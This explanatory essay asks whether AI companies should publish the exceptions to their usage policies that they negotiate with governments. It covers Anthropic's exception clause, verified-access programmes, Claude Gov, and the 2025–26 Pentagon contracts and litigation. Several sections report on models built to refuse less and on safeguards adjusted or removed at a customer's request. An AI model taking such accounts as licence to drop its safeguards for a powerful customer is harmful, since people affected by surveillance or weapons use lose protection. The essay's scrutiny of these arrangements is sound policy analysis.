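# Should Negotiated Exceptions to AI Usage Policies Be Publicly Disclosed?

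## What a negotiated exception is and what companies already say about theirs

AI companies publish usage policies, also called acceptable use policies, that set out what customers may do with their models. These policies typically forbid things like designing weapons, tracking people without their consent and breaking into computer systems. Several of the same companies sell to governments, whose soldiers, spies and police do some of these things lawfully and routinely. To make such a sale possible, a company can agree to a negotiated exception, a term that lets one customer do something the published policy forbids or that loosens the safeguards enforcing the policy. Companies have mostly kept the wording of these terms to themselves, and people disagree about whether they should publish it, show it only to a body that checks on the public's behalf, or keep it confidential.

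### The rules, and the clause that lets a government out of them

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs its Claude models, is a useful example because it is long and contains an explicit clause on exceptions. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in such documents. The policy binds "anyone who submits inputs" to Anthropic's products. This covers people using the Claude app, businesses whose software sends requests to Claude, customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider or reseller, and the end users of anything they build. If an army officer uses a contractor's planning tool that runs on Claude, the policy binds both the officer and the contractor.

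Most of the document is a list of prohibitions that apply to all users and all uses. Several of them rule out work that governments do. Users may not use Claude to develop weapons or software for targeting and fire control, or to track a person's location, communications or associations without consent. They also may not use it to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest, or to pick out content for a government to censor. The rest of the document sets conditions. For instance, a qualified person must review medical or credit recommendations, and a chatbot must disclose that it is one.

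Anthropic enforces these rules partly through its Safeguards Team, which monitors use and can warn a user, slow or limit their access, or cut it off. The company also relies on technical safeguards, which include refusals trained into the model and filters around it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the filters include classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for requests in a guarded field. When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability.

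These filters do not match the usage policy. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many that were clearly harmless, then retrained the classifier and cut the number of diverted requests by about 85% in its own tests. The classifier still blocks professional drug development, which the policy does not forbid. The policy also states that a blocked request is not necessarily a violation. A customer can therefore negotiate separately over what the policy permits and what the model will do.

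An agency that doesn't negotiate an exception gets the ordinary rules. Anthropic's terms for sales through Carahsoft, a reseller to the US government, require the customer to follow the Usage Policy and to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about its identity and use of the service.

The exception clause lets Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contractual restrictions and accompanying safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. Anthropic therefore writes the rule, agrees to the exception and decides whether the replacement is adequate, and it is also paid by the customer. The clause does not require Anthropic to consult an outsider, give notice or name the customer.

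As worded, the clause also allows any prohibition to be tailored, including the bans on biological weapons and facial recognition. The reference to legal authorities presumably rules out an exception for biological weapons, since no US agency has lawful authority to build them, but that limit comes from the law and not from any promise by Anthropic. The same wording appears in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June of that year. The rules around the clause have changed a good deal since then, with a single line on weapons growing into six, for example. The power to make exceptions to those rules has not changed.

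Private customers can also get smaller exceptions. Under the policy, users may not bypass Claude's guardrails, or train another AI model on its outputs, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Most of the controversy is about governments, but a disclosure rule written only for them would miss these authorizations.

The other large developers reserve similar discretion. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 bar customers from national security or intelligence work without the company's review and approval. Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm; it does not single out governments. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 forbids circumventing the company's safeguards unless the user belongs to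 an official testing team or otherwise has xAI's permission. Microsoft handles requests for looser filtering through application forms, and Meta announced its best-known exemption in a blog post. None of these policies commits the company to publishing a list of the exceptions it has approved.

### Exceptions, verified access and exemptions for a whole class

A verified-access programme loosens the rules without being a negotiated exception. It is a publicly announced scheme in which any customer who meets set criteria can apply for adjusted safeguards. Anthropic runs one for computer security. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the generally available models have safeguards that block most cyber work, to limit what attackers can do with them. The programme exists because these safeguards frequently interfere with work that the usage policy allows, such as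 a security firm attacking a client's network with the client's permission.

The programme, which Anthropic enlarged in October 2026, has three tiers. Defense Access is for work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems, with the owner's authorization, in order to test them. Specialized Access is for the same kind of testing on things like power grids and interbank transfer systems. The current help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the requirements in considerable detail:

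- Red Team Access allows up to 75 approved users per organisation and Specialized Access up to 25.
- A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation, or with a recent credit for finding a catalogued software flaw.
- A government red team must give its lead's name and approximate headcount, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply evidence of its skill.
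- Extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain off limits in every tier.

The page also includes the sentence "Our Usage Policy still applies in full," which most clearly separates the programme from a negotiated exception. An approved customer gets a model that blocks less but still may not do anything the policy prohibits.

The programme still leaves room for private judgment. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application together with the US government and does not publish a list of who has been accepted. According to an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, an applicant might fail because the company takes "a more cautious approach" with organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, given the risk that they pass the capabilities on. This is a slight difficulty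 for anyone who hopes published programmes will replace private deals, because the public route is hardest for the suppliers closest to the customers who want exceptions.

The same has happened in biology. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company was working with the US government on an access programme for life science professionals. The Life Sciences Verification Program now offers them models with more permissive biology safeguards. Microsoft has for years let Azure OpenAI customers apply for modified content filtering, which can mean switching some filters off.

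OpenAI has also published application requirements. Its *Trusted access for biology research* calls for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. But its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of the company's services to "select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI". There is little difference between a scheme like this and a deal. If the company chooses among its existing customers and weighs a range of indicators, an outsider who reads the criteria still cannot predict who gets in.

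An arrangement with a selected group can later become part of a programme with published terms. Before the October expansion, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to a group of organisations that secure critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. It has since moved those members into the programme's Specialized Access tier without asking them to seek approval again for current models.

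When a company exempts a whole class of users, nobody in it has to apply. Meta releases its Llama models for anyone to download, under an acceptable use policy that forbids military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 it announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Anyone could learn from the announcement that the ban no longer applied to these agencies. But the policy released with Llama 4 in April 2025 still contained the ban, so someone who read only the policy would have thought the agencies were still bound by it.

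A company can avoid that problem by writing the exemption into the policy. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, barred official law enforcement applications but allowed law enforcement organisations to do back-office tasks such as training and document summaries, and to analyse data to find missing persons. Police and people worried about the police could read the same terms.

The distinction matters because disclosure is more disputed in some of these cases than in others. A company that publicly exempts a class has already disclosed most of what anyone would ask for. When a company runs a verified-access programme, the criteria are public and the argument is mostly about naming the participants. With a negotiated exception, outsiders may know only what the company or its customer chooses to tell them.

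### Contract, safeguards or a special model

An exception can be in the wording of a contract, in the technical safeguards, or in a model built for the customer. Anthropic's two main public statements about its government work illustrate the difference.

In June 2024 Anthropic announced that two of its models were available to US intelligence agencies and other government users through Amazon's cloud. It also said it had written "a set of contractual exceptions" to its usage policy for carefully selected government agencies. The exceptions allowed legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. The company's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to act. All its other restrictions stayed in place, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship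 and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade on Anthropic's own scale of how dangerous a model could be.

The company disclosed quite a lot by industry standards. It identified the permitted category, gave examples, and listed bans that remained in place. It did not publish the contract language or name the agencies. It promised to evaluate its partnerships regularly, but not to report what it finds.

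A year later, in June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers working in classified environments. Agencies were already using them. The company said the models were better at handling intelligence documents, understanding languages that matter to national security, and analyzing cybersecurity data. It also said they "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

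How much of an exception that is depends on why the ordinary models were refusing. A model might refuse to process a document simply because it bears a secrecy marking, even when an authorized analyst only wants a summary. Training the model not to do this would correct an error without permitting anything the policy forbids. But a lower refusal rate could also cover requests that the policy does forbid to ordinary users, and the announcement doesn't show how much of the change is of each kind. Anthropic did not mention the 2024 exceptions in it, or the limit to AI Safety Level 2. It listed strategic planning, operational support and threat assessment among the possible uses, and these sound broader than foreign intelligence analysis. Some of them may need no exception, since the usage policy doesn't forbid strategic planning as such.

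A company can change either a customer's contract or the technology it supplies without changing the other. If a contract permits an agency to analyse intercepted messages but the company leaves the model as it is, the model may still refuse to do the analysis. If the company instead removes a filter but leaves the contract as it is, the customer can do something it has promised not to do, and the only remaining protections are that promise and any monitoring by the company. The company could then truthfully say that it had granted no exception to its usage policy, and a disclosure rule that covered only contract terms would not require it to reveal that it had removed the filter.

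### Five levels of disclosure

People often argue about disclosure as though a company must either publish a contract or keep it secret. There are at least five separate things it could make public:

1. that an exception exists;
2. the category of use it permits;
3. its text;
4. the customer who holds it;
5. how the customer uses it in practice.

A company can disclose a later item without disclosing the earlier ones. It could name an agency as a customer without saying what the agency may do, or describe a permitted category of use without naming anyone. The risks also differ. Confirming that some agency may use a model for foreign intelligence analysis reveals very little to an adversary, but describing which targets the analysts are studying would reveal a great deal.

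| Arrangement | Existence | Category of use | Text | Customer | Use in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 contractual exceptions | Public | Public, with examples | Not public | "Carefully selected" agencies, unnamed | Not public |
| Claude Gov | Models public; any contract exception unstated | Broad list of possible uses | Not public | US national security agencies, unnamed | Not public |
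| Cyber Verification Program | Public | Public, tier by tier | Criteria and main limits public | No list of participants | Not public |
| Meta's Llama exemption | Public | Broad: defence and national security | Announcement only | Class public; some contractors named | A few examples |

The column for use in practice is nearly empty and will probably stay that way longest, since the company itself may not know how a customer uses a model on a classified network. Disclosure has been most uneven in the columns for text and customer. The main departure from this pattern came with the US Department of Defense's contracts of 2025 and 2026, parts of which became public during a dispute over their terms.

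### What an outsider can work out about one agency

Suppose a newspaper reports that a US military command has bought access to Claude. A reader wants to know whether the command may use it for battlefield management, which generally means software that tracks where forces are and helps commanders direct them.

The usage policy prohibits tracking a person without consent, and it lists battlefield management as an example, along with facial recognition and predictive policing. If the command bought Claude on ordinary terms, the policy appears to prohibit it from using Claude this way.

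Under the government clause, the ban applies unless the command is one of the "certain governmental customers" and its contract lifts the ban. Anthropic announced in 2024 that it had signed contracts of this general kind, but the reader cannot tell whether this command has one.

The 2024 announcement permitted foreign intelligence analysis and left every other restriction in place, so the natural reading is that no agency had permission for battlefield management at that time. That reading is not certain, because foreign intelligence analysts can hardly avoid studying people who have not consented to it, and the exceptions must therefore have loosened the section of the policy that contains the battlefield ban. Only the contract would show how far. One of the uses Anthropic named, warning of military activity, also involves watching forces move, which is a large part of what battlefield management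 software does.

The announcement is also more than two years old. It covered a particular grade of model, and Anthropic has since built others for classified work. The company never promised to announce each new exception or change to an old one, so the lack of an announcement about this command is very weak evidence that no exception exists.

Now suppose the newspaper discovers that the command really is using Claude to follow enemy units. Readers still couldn't tell whether the command has an exception. Its contract may permit the use. The command may be breaking its contract, in which case Anthropic could suspend its access. Or Anthropic may think the ban on tracking "a person" doesn't cover tanks and ships, so the command needs no exception. Anthropic could show whether there was an exception by stating in one sentence whether this command has permission for battlefield management. It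 wouldn't have to publish the full contract or reveal where the command was looking.

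## How the terms of military AI contracts became public, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces. The official announcements named the companies and described the work in general terms, but gave very little information about how the companies had agreed the military could use their models. Much more is known now, partly because one of the later negotiations broke down in public.

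The form of the agreements made their terms hard to guess. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, identifies Anthropic's as a two-year Other Transaction agreement, a US contract form outside the standard federal procurement rules. Outsiders can look up the standard clauses in an ordinary federal contract, such as those on disputes, but in an Other Transaction agreement the parties negotiate most of the terms themselves.

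### The any-lawful-use memo

In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a memo on AI strategy. It gave the Department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. An any-lawful-use clause lets a government customer use a model for every purpose the law allows, whatever the company's usage policy says. (The agency that buys for civilian departments has since proposed something similar.)

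The memo also directed the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks this can reasonably be read to cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. A model that refuses a lawful military request restricts the military just as much as a contract clause does.

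The memo changed what an outsider needs to find out. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions started from the usage policy and added some things that agencies could do, whereas a contract with an any-lawful-use clause permits anything lawful, subject to whatever limits the parties negotiate. Anyone who learns that a contract contains the clause knows that the company has granted about the widest exception it could, but not which limits remain or whether the company has altered the model to match.

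### What the Anthropic lawsuit revealed

The Department had asked for these terms before the memo. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the Department and Anthropic began talks in autumn 2025 about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Department's internal AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic mostly agreed but refused to allow two uses: lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department then extended its demand to every existing and future deployment of Claude.

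On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The label lets the government exclude a supplier on the grounds that its products could expose military systems to threats such as spying or sabotage. No American company had received it before. Anthropic sued on 9 March, filing in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

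Anthropic argued that the Department had punished it for conditions the Department had previously accepted, so it had to describe the earlier terms. It told the court that a government-specific addendum to its usage policy permits agencies to analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence. It also wrote that its Claude Gov models are "less prone to refuse requests that would be prohibited in the civilian context", and gave handling classified documents, military operations and threat analysis as examples.

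The complaint goes further than the company's announcements. The 2025 announcement of Claude Gov did not explain why the models refused less. The complaint shows that at least some of the change comes from permitting uses that Anthropic forbids for everyone else. It also lists military operations, whereas the 2024 announcement mentioned only foreign intelligence analysis. But Anthropic described the addendum without attaching it. The complaint's three exhibits are a post by Trump, a post by Hegseth and a letter from Hegseth.

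*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a case summary in the Clearinghouse litigation database, adds that the usage policy was part of the Department's contract. If so, the two prohibitions were binding terms, and the Department was asking to be released from them.

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, denied it due process and gone beyond what the law on supply-chain risk allows. She struck down the designation made under that law and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. The Department remained free to buy AI from other companies.

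According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Lin's opinion also included three findings about the restrictions: both were contractual, Anthropic could not technologically enforce them after deployment, and it had no direct view of how the Department was using Claude. A company in that position can publish its terms but can't tell the public whether the customer is following them.

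The government won the parallel case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation that Hegseth had made under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for its views on regulating AI. It also gave less weight to Anthropic's lack of control. The company can't turn Claude off remotely, but it shapes how each new version behaves through training, and the Department can't keep using old versions forever.

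The opinion also recorded the Department's complaint that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic filed with the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the government's appeal in the California case was still open that month. Neither ruling penalises a company for publishing its terms. Lin's ruling protects a company that criticises its customer in public. The Washington ruling allows the Department to exclude a company for insisting on a limit, whether or not the limit is public. Judge Karen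 Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

### The clauses OpenAI chose to publish

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It described the agreement the next day in a blog post, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes several passages of the contract.

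The post opens with three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract language is more conditional than these lines, which read as flat prohibitions. It first allows the Department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", then sets limits mostly by referring to existing law.

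The weapons clause, for example, bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren (2026), a US senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law forbids the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main restriction is Directive 3000.09, the Department's own policy, which it could rewrite. The directive requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

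OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so the Department couldn't loosen the contract by loosening the rules. The published excerpt partly supports this, since it cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but it has no general sentence that freezes the other laws and policies. Tillipman argues that without the full agreement the public can't assess how the freeze would work.

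OpenAI also thinks the weapons clause matters less than where the model runs. It supplies the model only through the cloud, and it says a fully autonomous weapon would need the model installed on devices in the field. That argument doesn't apply to a person in an office using the model to choose targets.

The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On a natural reading, it allowed monitoring with some constraint. The clause also did not mention data the Department buys. Warren notes that the Department regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data.

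The deal caused an uproar. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the agreement was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March, two days after the original post, OpenAI published additional language. The first new sentence bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second extends this to deliberate tracking that uses commercially acquired personal data.

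Suppose an army unit buys phone location records and asks the model to trace everyone who has met a suspected foreign agent, and some of those people are American. The unit could argue that the February wording allowed this because the search was confined to one investigation. The March wording bars it from deliberately tracking the Americans, even with data it has bought, but the unit could still argue that it was tracking the agent and found the Americans only incidentally.

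Tillipman worries about this reply. She argues that the word "intentionally" may nullify the prohibition unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to cover foreseeable by-products of a search. The new language also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which she reads as leaving interpretation to the Department.

So the amendment was a real but limited improvement. She attributes it to the public backlash, not to formal legal review. It is the best example in this episode of a published term changing after criticism, though publication doesn't fully explain the change. People were also angry that OpenAI announced the deal hours after Hegseth moved against its competitor, and some would have objected to any wording.

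OpenAI did not publish the full agreement or identify the type of contract. It said it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but did not publish the clauses on termination or disputes. It also reported the Department's assurance that military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use the service without a new agreement, but the two published sentences do not contain this assurance, so readers cannot tell whether it is binding.

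The contract permits all lawful uses, and the most serious omission from the published clauses is which party prevails if OpenAI's safety stack blocks one. The safety stack is OpenAI's term for the classifiers and other technical safeguards it runs around the model. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over the stack and that cleared employees will stay involved. Tillipman thinks the stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it can stop a use as it happens, while a contractor's legal remedies usually arrive months or years later.

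OpenAI also wrote that other AI labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It was defending its own deal at the time and named no lab in that sentence, but the description fits what Anthropic told the court about Claude Gov nine days later.

### Leaks about Google and about use in war

In April 2026, press reports described a term in Google's agreement with the Department under which Google would adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If the reports are right, Google gave the government control over its technical safeguards, whereas OpenAI says it controls its own.

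However, a single reported term leaves open important questions, such as whether Google may decline a request and whether some settings are off limits. "Adjusting" a filter could mean stopping it from blocking harmless logistics questions, or it could mean switching it off. To tell which, an outsider would need to read the exact sentence in the contract, and probably the sentences around it.

Remarks to staff have also become public. In an all-hands meeting in early March, Altman told OpenAI employees that they do not get to make operational decisions. He also predicted that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever you want." The first remark is decent evidence of how OpenAI understands its own deal, but the second is weak evidence of xAI's terms because it is a guess about a competitor.

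Nearly everything the public knows about how the military uses AI in practice comes from press reporting. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude has generated proposed targets in the US campaign in Iran through Maven, a Palantir system. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* cites a March Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model in Iran for purposes including target identification. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. His answer is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic had no direct view of how the Department used its model.

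### The announcement of 1 May 2026

On 1 May the Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. The announcement officially disclosed which companies had agreements and the category of use, though that category, "lawful operational use", is very broad.

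The Department did not publish any of the contracts. It cited its existing AI use as evidence of success, saying that more than 1.3 million staff had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents in five months. Readers can't tell from these figures whether Google has any limits on surveillance or, if it does, whether they match OpenAI's.

### Senator Warren's questions

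Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth in March about the dispute with Anthropic. On 6 July she wrote again, complaining that the Department had given no details of the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard, despite earlier requests from Congress. She asked for answers by 20 July, in unclassified form as far as practicable.

Several of her questions are good ones for anyone trying to compare negotiated exceptions:

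- What is the full language agreed with each of the eight companies, and what changes did anyone propose during the talks?
- Are the terms identical for all eight, and if not, why not?
- Did the Department offer any of them narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic?
- Is OpenAI's language as of 1 May the same as the language it published in February?
- Do the agreements allow incidental surveillance of people who are not the target?

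OpenAI's blog post gives the clauses as they stood when it was published. The parties can amend them at any time, so the published wording may no longer apply. Anthropic's 2024 announcement may be out of date for the same reason.

Warren also asked whether the Department plans to change Directive 3000.09, which would test OpenAI's claim that its contract preserves the 2023 version. The Department is not known to have answered publicly. Its silence is relevant to the idea of telling overseers but not the public, because a senator was still asking for the text in July. Other members of Congress may have seen it in confidence, but Warren's account of the earlier requests does not indicate that they did.

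### What The Intercept obtained

In September 2026, The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of contract documents. It had sued for them, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets the public request government records. The pages cover the July 2025 agreements with all four companies and some later amendments. The government had blacked out large parts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

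The remaining text describes a closer relationship than a software sale. All four companies agreed to brief the Department on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. They also agreed to give feedback on its AI strategy, forecast risks and take part in simulated exercises. The Department could in turn share test data and brief them on its missions, threats and plans. The language the agreements share describes refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

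Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and military conflict, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on the military. Her point has some merit, but "autonomous systems" is a broad term that includes supply vehicles and drones that only take photographs. A company can work on those and still refuse to let its model be used to choose whom to shoot. The phrase shows that the companies had agreed to work close to the limits they had set, but not that they had crossed them.

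OpenAI's post had presented its engineers as a safeguard, saying that cleared staff would stay "in the loop". The documents include an amendment dated 27 February that also gives these engineers the job of helping government staff install and use the system. It allows OpenAI to send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. An engineer could do both jobs, but someone whose task is to make the system work for a commander is an awkward choice to oversee its use.

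The government redacted the same amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, which may well describe how the limits work in practice. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released on Google and xAI, but this isn't alarming in itself because the documents aren't comparable. The Intercept had received only OpenAI's agreement for classified networks and was still waiting for the other companies' agreements.

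### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One of the documents, an expanded version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI was to deliver. It defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". That phrase led to a long argument, which The Intercept set out in a separate article, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

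At first the evidence that OpenAI had accepted this looked strong. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts and had told the government to leave out drafts. None of the pages was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to the contents of P00003. When The Intercept asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Department of Defense whether the version with the phrase was the final one, the lawyer said it was the signed and executed contract.

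Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that confirmation because the Department needed more time to look into the matter. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the Department's research chief, then called the outlet. He suggested that the document might have been a draft but said he wasn't sure what it was. He promised to explain fully how officials came to release it, and later stopped replying.

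OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had never agreed to contract language requiring minimal refusal rates. He said the document was an early draft from the Department, and that OpenAI rejected the wording and the Department agreed to remove it. Days later, the government's lawyer also said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but had no definite date for it. Jacob Bliss, a Department spokesperson, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

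Both denials may be true. The paper signed on 6 February shows that OpenAI agreed to something called P00003, but drafts often carry the same number as the final version, and government offices sometimes release the wrong file. Bliss's statement is narrower than OpenAI's, though. It covers only active contracts, so it would be true even if the phrase had once been in force and a later amendment had removed it. The government's lawyer also confirmed the document and then withdrew the confirmation, and nobody has explained why.

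The version that OpenAI signed on 27 February could help to settle this. It contains an item with the same heading, on testing and refining OpenAI Mission Models, and the government has redacted the text beneath it. OpenAI did not give The Intercept the full contract either. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case, so neither is a neutral party.)

Nobody disputes that the Department asked for such a model, and the request fits the January memo's call for models free of usage policy constraints. The meaning of the phrase is less clear. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that it probably referred to little or no safeguards. It could also have meant only that the model would stop refusing ordinary military paperwork. The document doesn't describe the requests the model was supposed to stop refusing.

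### Project Nimbus, an earlier case

The same questions had already come up outside the United States. In 2021 Israel's government awarded Google and Amazon a large contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud services, including AI tools, to its ministries and military. When employees and campaigners objected, Google replied that its ordinary terms of service and acceptable use policy applied.

Journalists later obtained Israeli government documents describing adjusted terms for the contract, and also reported that the contract barred the companies from cutting off Israel's access for breaking their terms of service. If that report is accurate, Google's reply was misleading even if some version of its policy did apply, because the policy is much weaker for a customer Google has promised not to suspend than for anyone else. A duty to disclose only permitted uses would miss a term like this,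 which allows no new use but limits how the company can respond to a forbidden one.

The table sets out how far each channel got, using the five levels of disclosure.

| Channel | Level of disclosure reached | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Court filings and rulings (Anthropic) | Existence, customer and category of use; the two limits in dispute; one contested episode of use | Wording of the government addendum, which the complaint only describes |
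| Voluntary excerpts (OpenAI) | Existence, customer, category and part of the text | The rest of the text, the type of contract, and who prevails if safeguards block a lawful use |
| Leaks and press reports (Google; Claude in Iran) | One reported term on safeguards; some use in practice | Wording of the Google term and any limits on it; most use |
| Official announcement (eight companies) | Existence, customer and a very broad category | All text, any remaining limits, and differences between companies |
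| Congress (Warren's letters) | No new terms; a public list of unanswered questions | The contract language she asked for |
| Freedom of information (The Intercept) | Part of the text of all four 2025 agreements and of OpenAI's later ones | New deliverables, the oversight section, the final wording on Mission Models, and other companies' classified agreements |
| Leaked Israeli documents (Project Nimbus) | Existence, customer and the reported substance of some adjusted terms | The full contract and most use in practice |

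## The case for publishing exceptions

Supporters of publishing negotiated exceptions think outsiders shouldn't have to depend on lawsuits and leaks to learn what an AI company permits. They argue that nobody can check a usage policy without knowing its exceptions, that users and staff rely on the published version, and that private contracts are the wrong place to settle rules on surveillance and weapons.

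### Checking a claim about what a company forbids

A company that bans a use in its policy is claiming that the ban applies to all its customers, but it applies only to those without an exception. Outsiders who don't know which customers have exceptions can't tell from the policy whom the ban covers.

Testing the model doesn't help much either. A researcher can open an account, ask the model to plan a disinformation campaign and record whether it refuses, but this only tests what an ordinary customer gets. A customer with an exception has different terms and may also have a different model that the researcher can't access, as the agencies using Claude Gov do.

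Suppose a journalist shows that a ministry used an AI company's model to identify anonymous critics of the government. If the company publishes its exceptions and the ministry has none, the ministry broke the rules and the company has to explain why it didn't stop this. If the ministry has an exception, the company has to defend granting it. A company that publishes nothing can reply that it takes violations seriously and doesn't discuss individual customers, and the journalist can't take the matter further.

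The same argument came up in an online discussion of Anthropic's partnership with Palantir in late 2024. After an Anthropic employee defended the partnership, a commenter replied that if the company had obtained promises that the government wouldn't use Claude offensively, it should make them public. The employee checked internally and reported that the partnership was still subject to the exceptions Anthropic had announced that June.

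This didn't satisfy everyone, because Anthropic's help page introduced its exception for foreign intelligence analysis with the words "For example", which left open whether there were others. A commenter wrote that if there were no others, Anthropic could easily promise to publish every exception it makes.

The help page also said that all other restrictions still applied, which is decent evidence against the suspicion. But that sentence might refer to every government contract or only to the kind in the example. The employee's answer covered one partnership, and Anthropic has not made the promise. Anthropic's lawsuit later also mentioned military operations, so the commenter had good reason to want more than an example.

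Most checks of this kind would require a company to publish who holds an exception and what category of use it covers. The exact wording of an exception matters when people disagree about its limits.

### Who relies on the published policy

Companies present their usage policies as evidence that they are responsible, and some people choose a product or an employer partly because of those policies. If a company has privately agreed to exceptions, these people have relied on an incomplete account of its rules.

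The reaction to OpenAI's military deal suggests that many of them care. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, cites early reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300% after the announcement. Together with the staff letter supporting Anthropic, the uninstalls show that some users and staff will act on the terms a company gives to a customer they have no connection to. They don't show that people had read the usage policy, and a large percentage rise could still be a small share of users.

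Staff may know little more than the public. A commenter in the Palantir discussion guessed that very few Anthropic employees had seen the government contracts. There is less evidence about investors, and none of these critics gives an example of one who was misled. But the government excluded Anthropic because it refused to drop two contractual limits, and an investor who had read only the usage policy would not have known that those limits were under negotiation.

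*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) describes a related problem. Some developers release a model with no public restrictions on its use, then restrict commercial customers through private contracts. Regulators and the public may therefore believe that there are no rules. With a negotiated exception, the public makes the opposite mistake and believes that the rules are stricter than they are.

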